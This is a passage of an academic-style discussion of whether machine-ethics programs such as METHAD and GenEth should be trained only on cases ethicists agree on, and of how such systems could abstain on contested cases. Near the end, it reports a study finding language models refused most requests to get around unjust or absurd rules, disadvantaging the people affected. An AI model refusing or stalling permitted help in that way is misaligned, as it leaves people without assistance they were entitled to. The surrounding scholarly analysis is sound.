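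Suppose a program multiplies each benefit by its probability and compares the result with the pain. With invented numbers, the adult's 90% chance of a benefit of 10 gives 9, against pain of 2, so the program recommends the operation. The child's 1% chance of the same benefit gives 0.1, against pain of 6. The program will recommend stopping treatment unless it counts a unit of benefit as worth more than 60 units of pain, which is far above any ordinary weighting. Yet many thoughtful people found Charlie's case agonising. Some think that parents are entitled to take a long shot, and some doubt that anyone should discount a child's small chance of life in this way. Neither view changes the verdict on the adult's operation, so the program could not learn either view from cases like his, however many it was given.

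The argument is weakest at step 2. METHAD's 69 cases included some about abortion and futile treatment, and the team did not strictly select them for agreement. The published examples do fit step 2, however. In one, a ten-year-old with leukaemia is suffering from the side effects of chemotherapy, and the parents want it stopped. METHAD recommends continuing because the treatment is highly effective and the child's prognosis is very promising. Charlie's case also involved a suffering child and a dispute between parents and doctors, but the prognosis was far worse, and the parents wanted treatment while the doctors opposed it. It isn't obvious how much of what a program learned from the leukaemia case would apply to Charlie's.

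Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also argue that METHAD can at best match ethics committees, because it learns only from their verdicts. They contrast it with a lung cancer detection program trained on scans whose diagnoses doctors had later confirmed, including early scans on which radiologists had missed the cancer. Those hard cases allowed the program to outperform radiologists. Adding contested cases would not help METHAD in the same way, because in ethics no later test reveals who was right. The cases would show only how opinion divides. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues do allow that a program combining verdicts from many committees would probably do better than any one of them, especially in an emergency.

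They suggest the team could reply that there may be a "grey zone" where the right answer is unclear. For decisions about children, the bioethicist Lynn Gillam calls it a zone of parental discretion. Within that zone, METHAD could show that some ways of weighting the factors favour ending treatment and others favour continuing, which would help people see where they disagree. This is a good use for such a program, but it requires a range of weights that reasonable people actually hold, and contested cases are the natural place to find one.

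In October 2022, Meier, Hein and colleagues replied to their critics in *Clinical Ethics*. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they divide the commentaries into specific criticisms of how they developed METHAD and the general question of whether anyone should use such systems. The objection about Charlie Gard bears on both. Elsewhere the team has accepted much of that objection. METHAD was, after all, only meant to reproduce committees' recommendations. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* (2022), Meier explains that the team never meant to build a replacement for human decision-making. The article also reports the team's conclusion that machine intelligence is not yet sophisticated enough to risk using it to make judgements about real patients.

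These modest aims answer the complaint that METHAD cannot outdo a committee, but they don't fully address the worry about difficult cases, because the team also suggests using METHAD to train medical students and aspiring ethicists. A student who practised on clear cases might conclude that the same weights settle the hard ones.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues would instead train a program on very large numbers of ordinary people's judgements about short, simple cases. This could still capture disagreement, because short cases can be contested, as the trolley problem shows, and a large sample records how many people take each side. They also recommend checking first that the judgements don't depend on irrelevant wording. But their proposal assumes that judgements about short cases carry over to long clinical ones, which is close to the assumption they question in METHAD and would have to be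 tested. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 44 publications on the subject, only one of which was based on empirical research.

### Evidence from machine learning

Researchers in other parts of machine learning have experimented with removing difficult examples from training data, and their results are mixed.

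*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, an early dataset of more than 130,000 moral examples. To test whether language models could predict widely shared moral judgements, the team avoided divisive dilemmas and discarded examples on which labellers disagreed. Some of the longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the team kept only posts on which at least 95% of voters agreed. ETHICS also has a "hard" test set, whose examples are difficult for language models even though people agree on the answers. A high score on either the standard or the hard test set shows that a model can reproduce shared judgements, but not how it would handle a contested case.

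In the same year, *Dataset Cartography*, by Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, tracked a language model's confidence in each example's assigned label during training. The model's confidence stayed high on some examples and fluctuated on others, which the researchers called ambiguous. It stayed low on a few, and many of those turned out to have the wrong label. A model trained on only the most ambiguous third of the examples did about as well on familiar kinds of test as one trained on all of them, and better on unfamiliar kinds. The model still needed some easy examples, because training could fail on a small set of ambiguous ones alone.

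For ethics, this would suggest removing mistakes, keeping close calls and including enough clear cases to get started. The comparison is loose, however, because the examples came from language tasks with accepted answers and were ambiguous for the model, not necessarily for people. Ethicists may all agree on a case that is difficult for a model.

A later experiment supports leaving difficult examples out. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), Gao, Li and colleagues trained language models on pairs of answers, labelled to show which was better. In tests with four models and two datasets, the most difficult pairs made the models worse. Removing those pairs raised the models' win rates on a standard comparison of answers by 9 to 16%. Models with more capacity could handle harder pairs. If the same holds for moral cases, contested ones might hinder a small program like METHAD but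 help a large one.

Two other studies concern what happens when a single label hides a disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why people disagree about which of two answers is better. Most of the disagreement came from things like unclear requests and different tastes in style, and much less came from carelessness. But reward models, which learn to score answers as people would, did not reliably distinguish pairs that divided people from pairs on which they agreed. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models are poor at predicting where people will disagree. Training them to reason towards answers that a computer can check generally improves them at other tasks, but it made them worse at this one.

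### What exclusion gains

These results make selection for agreement look better than its critics sometimes admit, because a builder who keeps contested cases can easily misuse them. Suppose three members of a panel weigh duties as P does and two weigh them as Q does. If the builder labels every case by majority vote, P's side wins whenever the two sides differ. The program will learn P's weights as if they were settled, and nothing in the result will show that two of the five ethicists disagree. Leaving out the contested cases at least keeps the builder from taking a side without disclosing it.

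Leaving out contested cases also makes the labels easier to defend. If a patient's family challenges the training data, the builder can say that all the ethicists she consulted agreed on every case. She could not say that if a case had been labelled by three votes to two, and the family might reasonably ask why their mother's treatment should depend on who the fifth panel member was.

Leaving out contested cases avoids false precision in the training labels, but the advice may still be falsely precise. METHAD gives a number for any case a user enters, including one unlike anything in its training data. Coin and Dubljević object that its scale has no neutral midpoint, because the team counts 0.5 or more as a recommendation to treat. An output of exactly 0.5 must be rare, so that rule alone changes little. The more important problem is that 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite recommendations, even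 though the cases may be practically the same.

Meier and colleagues point out that the program's numerical output can be used to flag borderline cases for closer scrutiny. That would be useful if outputs near 0.5 corresponded to the cases that divide ethicists, but a builder who has only agreed cases cannot check whether they do. Even if she trains the program only on agreed cases, she has a good reason to keep the contested ones and test the program on them.

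## Whether a machine can act only where ethicists agree

Leaving out contested cases would matter much less if the machine never had to decide one. The Andersons defend their method by arguing that machines should be kept out of decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They write that if ethicists cannot reach a consensus in some domain, "it would be unwise to permit such systems to function within it". According to Stanford CIS's *Can we trust robots to make moral decisions?*, Anderson and the other professors its writer spoke to all agreed that machines should stay out of areas of moral controversy.

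### The Andersons' defence

The Andersons expect people to agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. People arguing about what they owe each other often have a position of their own to protect. In the article by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons compare thinking about machines to Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society. Someone who asks how a robot should treat people has to consider that she may one day be the neediest of them.

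They also think it unfair to reject machine ethics because of a few extreme dilemmas, such as a car that has to choose whom to hit. Most ethical decisions are smaller. Their eldercare robot continually weighs a resident's wishes against a doctor's instructions, watches for signs that she is incapacitated, and keeps enough charge to do its job. Giving up on machine ethics would not keep machines out of these situations. Some already act without supervision, and they will do so without ethical constraints unless somebody adds them. Hospitals let a new nurse hand out tablets even though she could not settle a dispute about life support, and a machine could have a similarly limited job.

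The defence needs four premises:

1. Agreed cases cover the work people want the machine to do.
2. The machine can recognise a contested case.
3. It can pass the case to a person in time.
4. Passing the case on does not itself favour one side.

Whether they hold depends on the machine's job. A robot that reminds care home residents to take their medicine is a favourable example for the Andersons, but a program that advises an intensive-care unit on whether to keep a patient on a ventilator is a much harder case.

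### Whether agreed cases cover the work

Much of the reminder robot's work is uncontroversial. It should issue reminders on time, fetch a nurse for a resident in distress, and let someone put off a tablet that would only make him a little more comfortable. But contested cases arise even in mostly uncontroversial domains. P and Q, the two hypothetical ethicists who weigh autonomy and benefit differently, disagree about whether to interrupt a phone call for a vitamin tablet, and residents make phone calls every day. If one contested case ruled out a whole domain, the builder would have to give up medication reminders. She could instead rule out only the contested cases, but then the robot would have to recognise them.

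Involving a machine doesn't resolve the dispute between P and Q, which is about how much the resident's wishes matter. They would also disagree if a nurse were holding the tablet.

Machines also raise moral questions of their own. The Andersons think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the article by Poulsen and colleagues, would let care robots mimic human feelings, and denies that this is deception if the robot really follows ethical principles. All three are sympathetic to machine ethics, but they disagree about how a machine should treat us.

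The contributors also discuss whether a care robot should bring a patient a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons would have the robot contact the patient's doctor instead, if the doctor has asked to be told about heavy drinking. Poulsen would always put wellbeing above pleasure. Erica Neely thinks a care robot should probably refuse, but that a robot that only fetches things for its owner should bring the wine. She also thinks the harm to health would hardly matter in palliative care. These answers may be compatible, since they assume different robots and patients. A builder could probably get agreement by specifying the facts, but would need a separate case for each set of facts.

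The cases ethicists agree on cover less of what people need in intensive care. Ethicists agree that doctors must respect a competent adult's refusal of a ventilator, but staff are more likely to want advice when the patient is unconscious and her family and doctors disagree. The consultants who considered the vegetative patient's case gave varied recommendations in most versions of it. Meier and Hein suggest informal guidance in less controversial cases, which fits the Andersons' defence but excludes most of the decisions a unit would want help with.

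### Recognising a contested case

In what engineers call selective classification, a program may decline to answer. C. K. Chow studied this in 1957 and 1970, assuming the probabilities are fully known. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and passing a case on counts as a loss of t. Chow's rule is to answer only if the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − t. If calling a nurse is a fifth as bad as making a mistake, the robot should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 80%.

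In ethics, the natural substitute for this probability is the share of ethicists who would give the verdict. But if a program is trained only on cases where ethicists agree, that share is 100% in every training case, so the program has no examples of cases that split ethicists six to four.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses a strategy that does not need these probabilities. The program starts with a class of possible rules and keeps every rule that gives the right label in all the training cases. It answers a new case only if all the remaining rules give the same label. In ethics, the rules would be moral principles, and the program would answer only when all the principles that fit the training cases agree.

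If the correct rule is in the class, such a program never gives a wrong answer. The correct rule fits every training label, so it is among the rules that remain, and any unanimous verdict must match it. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases.

For P and Q, each rule is a ratio of autonomy's weight to benefit's, and the agreed cases allow any ratio between 1/3 and 3. Letting the resident finish her phone call rates 1 higher on autonomy and 1 lower on benefit than interrupting her, so ratios above 1 favour letting her finish and ratios below 1 favour interrupting. The robot abstains because the agreed cases allow both.

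For rules like these, the program can avoid trying every ratio by using El-Yaniv and Wiener's method. It adds the new case to the training set with one label, then with the opposite label, and checks each time whether some rule fits. Labelling the phone call "let her finish" leaves the ratios between 1 and 3, and labelling it "interrupt" leaves those between 1/3 and 1. Since both labels are possible, the program abstains.

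The table applies the strategy to all 16 ways in which respecting a resident's wishes can gain on autonomy and lose on benefit.

| Gain on autonomy | Benefit loss of 1 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 3 | Loss of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstain | Abstain | Override | Override |
| 2 | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| 3 | Respect | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| 4 | Respect | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

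The robot answers exactly the four cases on which P and Q agree, although nobody has shown it a contested case. P's rule and Q's both fit every agreed case, so both remain candidates, and the robot has no unanimous verdict when they conflict. More generally, if every member of any panel follows some rule in the program's class, the program will never answer a case that divides the panel. This result strongly supports the Andersons, because a system can learn from agreed cases alone which cases to leave unanswered.

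The drawback is that the robot would abstain often, on three quarters of cases if the 16 combinations were equally common. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with a finite class of rules, the share of unanswered cases shrinks as the training set grows, but their proof assumes that the training cases are a random sample of the cases the program will meet. Training only on cases the ethicists agree on breaks that assumption, and the robot will still abstain on every case that divides the panel, however many agreed cases the builder adds. With an infinite class of rules, the program may in the worst case have to abstain on everything.

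GenEth cannot currently use this strategy because it keeps only one principle. In its medication cases, benefit bounds of 3 and 4 both fit the ethicist's verdicts. A program that kept both would abstain when the benefit is exactly 3, whereas GenEth notifies the supervisor. METHAD also bases its advice on a single set of weights. Its builders trained it ten times on each split of their data, so a hospital could keep all ten versions and treat disagreement among them as a warning. That would be less reliable than El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy because METHAD's weights do not reproduce every label.

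Researchers are still developing methods that abstain when the rules that fit the data disagree, as in *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026). *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) instead keeps a single rule and uses that rule's mistakes on the training data to learn when to abstain. This would not help GenEth, whose principle makes no mistakes on its training cases, unless the builder put the contested cases back into the training data.

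El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee fails when the program lacks a relevant feature, because then the correct rule is not among those it can learn. Suppose a resident declines her sleeping aid just after her son tells her the tablets cost too much. The robot scores the case as (3, −1), like any other refusal of a sleeping aid, and every remaining rule favours accepting her refusal. An ethicist might well want a nurse to talk to her alone. The robot doesn't abstain, because none of its rules takes account of pressure from relatives. More cases described only by autonomy and benefit would not change that.

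Wrong scores can also make a case look unanimous when it isn't, though this is easier to guard against. If the resident was half asleep when she declined, scoring the gain in autonomy as 2 may be as reasonable as scoring it as 3. The robot accepts the refusal at (3, −1) but abstains at (2, −1). A builder could have the robot try every plausible score and answer only if the verdict stays the same.

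### Locating the source of a dispute

When a machine hands a contested case to people, they would benefit from knowing what the dispute is about. Anderson and Anderson claim that GenEth reveals "precisely the nature of the disagreement" by showing whether it concerns features, degrees or relative weights.

GenEth's procedure supports only part of this claim. The program resolves contradictions only by adding features or widening scales, so it cannot record that two people weigh the same numbers differently. If P and Q both entered the phone call, GenEth would prompt for a difference between the two cases, even though there is none.

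A builder could locate the dispute by having each ethicist enter the case separately and comparing the entries:

- If they list different features, they disagree at least about what is relevant.
- If they list the same features with different numbers, they disagree about degrees.
- If their numbers match and their verdicts differ, they disagree about relative weights.

P and Q would turn out to disagree about how much weight each feature should get. But the comparison can mislead if an ethicist relies on a feature she has not mentioned, because she will then seem to weigh the other features differently.

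Degrees and weights are also hard to separate. P doubles every autonomy differential, which gives the phone call a total of 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. Someone who weighed the two duties equally but saw twice as much autonomy at stake in every case would get 1 × 2 − 1 = 1, and would agree with P about every other case too. The builder can therefore tell them apart only by their scores, and only if both use the numbers in the same way. The builder could first ask them to agree on some reference points, for instance that waking a dozing resident counts as a loss of 1 on autonomy.

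GenEth therefore helps by making ethicists write down their features and scores, but the diagnosis comes from comparing them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study language models. Three people judged each moral question and chose reasons from a list, and the models did the same. Recording reasons can reveal a difference in features even when the verdicts match, a difference GenEth would not detect.

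### Language models and contested questions

Much recent work on moral indecision concerns language models, which have no explicit set of consistent principles to compare. The question is whether they are uncertain about the cases that divide people.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two patients should get the only available kidney. When one patient was better placed in every respect, people typically agreed more than 90% of the time, and the models chose the same patient. In controversial cases, the models often chose the patient most people had not. The researchers also offered a coin flip. People used it in all kinds of cases, but the models hardly ever did, and rewording the option as "I need more information" made little difference overall.

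The team then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin. The training seems to have taught the models to abstain more often, but not when to abstain. More than 60% of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models picked a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. This is a demanding test, since one person's hesitation is hard to predict. The participants were also not ethicists, and stronger models have appeared since.

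Other studies report different levels of hesitation in models. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most recent models abstained on fewer than 1% of moral questions about people from different groups. An older model, Gemma 2 9B, abstained on 99.2% of one set of yes-or-no questions when asked directly, but on only 3.4% when the prompt contained an easy puzzle. If a system recognised contested questions, its abstention rate should not change so much with the form of the prompt. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models' hesitation with the share of people choosing each action. Claude 3 Haiku hesitated over much the same cases as people did, while the indecision of some other models looked more like random uncertainty.

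*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) has the most encouraging result. When models and human annotators disagreed, most often the model had chosen "Unknown/Hard to Say" and the person had taken a side. Models also hesitated on the same dimensions as the annotators. Perhaps models identify contested questions better in legal philosophy than in kidney allocation, or perhaps the difference comes from how researchers offer the option to abstain. Until someone tests models on cases where ethicists are known to disagree, a builder has little reason to rely on a model's hesitation to identify contested cases.

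### Whether a person can take over in time

A care home usually has a nurse on duty, and a vitamin tablet can wait. Even an antibiotic can often wait long enough for the robot to find someone. The reminder robot therefore meets the third premise easily, provided it does not refer so many cases to the nurses that they start to ignore it.

Abstaining is harder for a robot in a private home. In the article by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons argue that machines are needed because there are too few carers, and their example is a robot for someone who wants to stay at home when no trained person is available. That same shortage may leave nobody to take over when the robot abstains from a contested case.

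Cars have even less time. Ben Byford points out in the same article that passengers may not stay alert enough to take control, so it may be safer for a self-driving car never to hand over at short notice. Fabio Fossa argues that machines that freeze whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation would no longer be autonomous and would lose much of their appeal. These objections are serious for driving, which is one of the domains where the Andersons expect agreement. Builders could still settle some of the hard cases when they write the program, but they would be deciding without knowing the particular circumstances.

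In intensive care, a committee can meet before a unit decides whether to continue ventilation for another week, but not while a newly arrived patient is struggling to breathe. A program that only gives advice does no direct harm by abstaining, because the doctors decide anyway, but it gives them no help when they have the least time to think.

How people respond when a machine abstains also matters. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), researchers have established that abstention can improve a system's performance, but have only begun to study how users react to it. The few earlier studies did not cover uncertain decisions without immediate feedback. Clinical ethics consists largely of such decisions, so nobody yet knows whether a doctor would treat an abstention as a reason to consult colleagues or as permission to do what she already intended.

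### What happens while nobody has decided

Suppose a resident refuses a medicine whose benefit falls exactly between the cases ethicists have judged, so that the principles consistent with those cases conflict on whether to notify a supervisor. If the robot abstains by passing the case to a nurse, it has told the staff, and if it keeps quiet, the resident's wish prevails. In this dilemma, which Anderson and Anderson use as an example, every way of abstaining is also one of the two contested actions.

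When an advisory program gives no advice, the ventilator keeps running, so for the moment the family that wants treatment gets what it asked for. Fossa describes a similar problem in the article by Poulsen and colleagues. A very weak patient of sound judgement decides to stop eating, and her care robot continues to feed her safely, though it may be wronging her. A machine that returns to its routine whenever a case is contested would keep feeding her.

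Refusing to help can also favour one side. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested language models from seven families on requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined to help in 75% of their responses, which disadvantaged the people subject to the rules.

Abstention may also affect some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls it "far from a neutral fix", because some people get decisions made with a program's help and others get decisions made by humans alone. If a program is less certain about under-represented groups, abstention can widen existing disparities. In a care home, the robot's autonomy scores might be least certain for residents with dementia or those who speak little of the local language. It would then report their refusals to staff more often than other residents'.

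The Andersons' best response is to ask ethicists what the machine should do until a person has decided. Ethicists who disagree about a case may agree about this. P and Q might both accept waiting ten minutes for the phone call to end, since the vitamin will do as much good later. Residents could also say in advance whom the robot should tell when they decline tablets, so that it follows their choice instead of siding with P or Q.

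Keeping a patient on a ventilator leaves open the option of stopping later, but stopping usually can't be undone. Someone who thinks treatment should end could therefore accept two more days of it while a committee meets. She would find this much harder if the patient were in pain, because two more days of pain are part of what she objects to.
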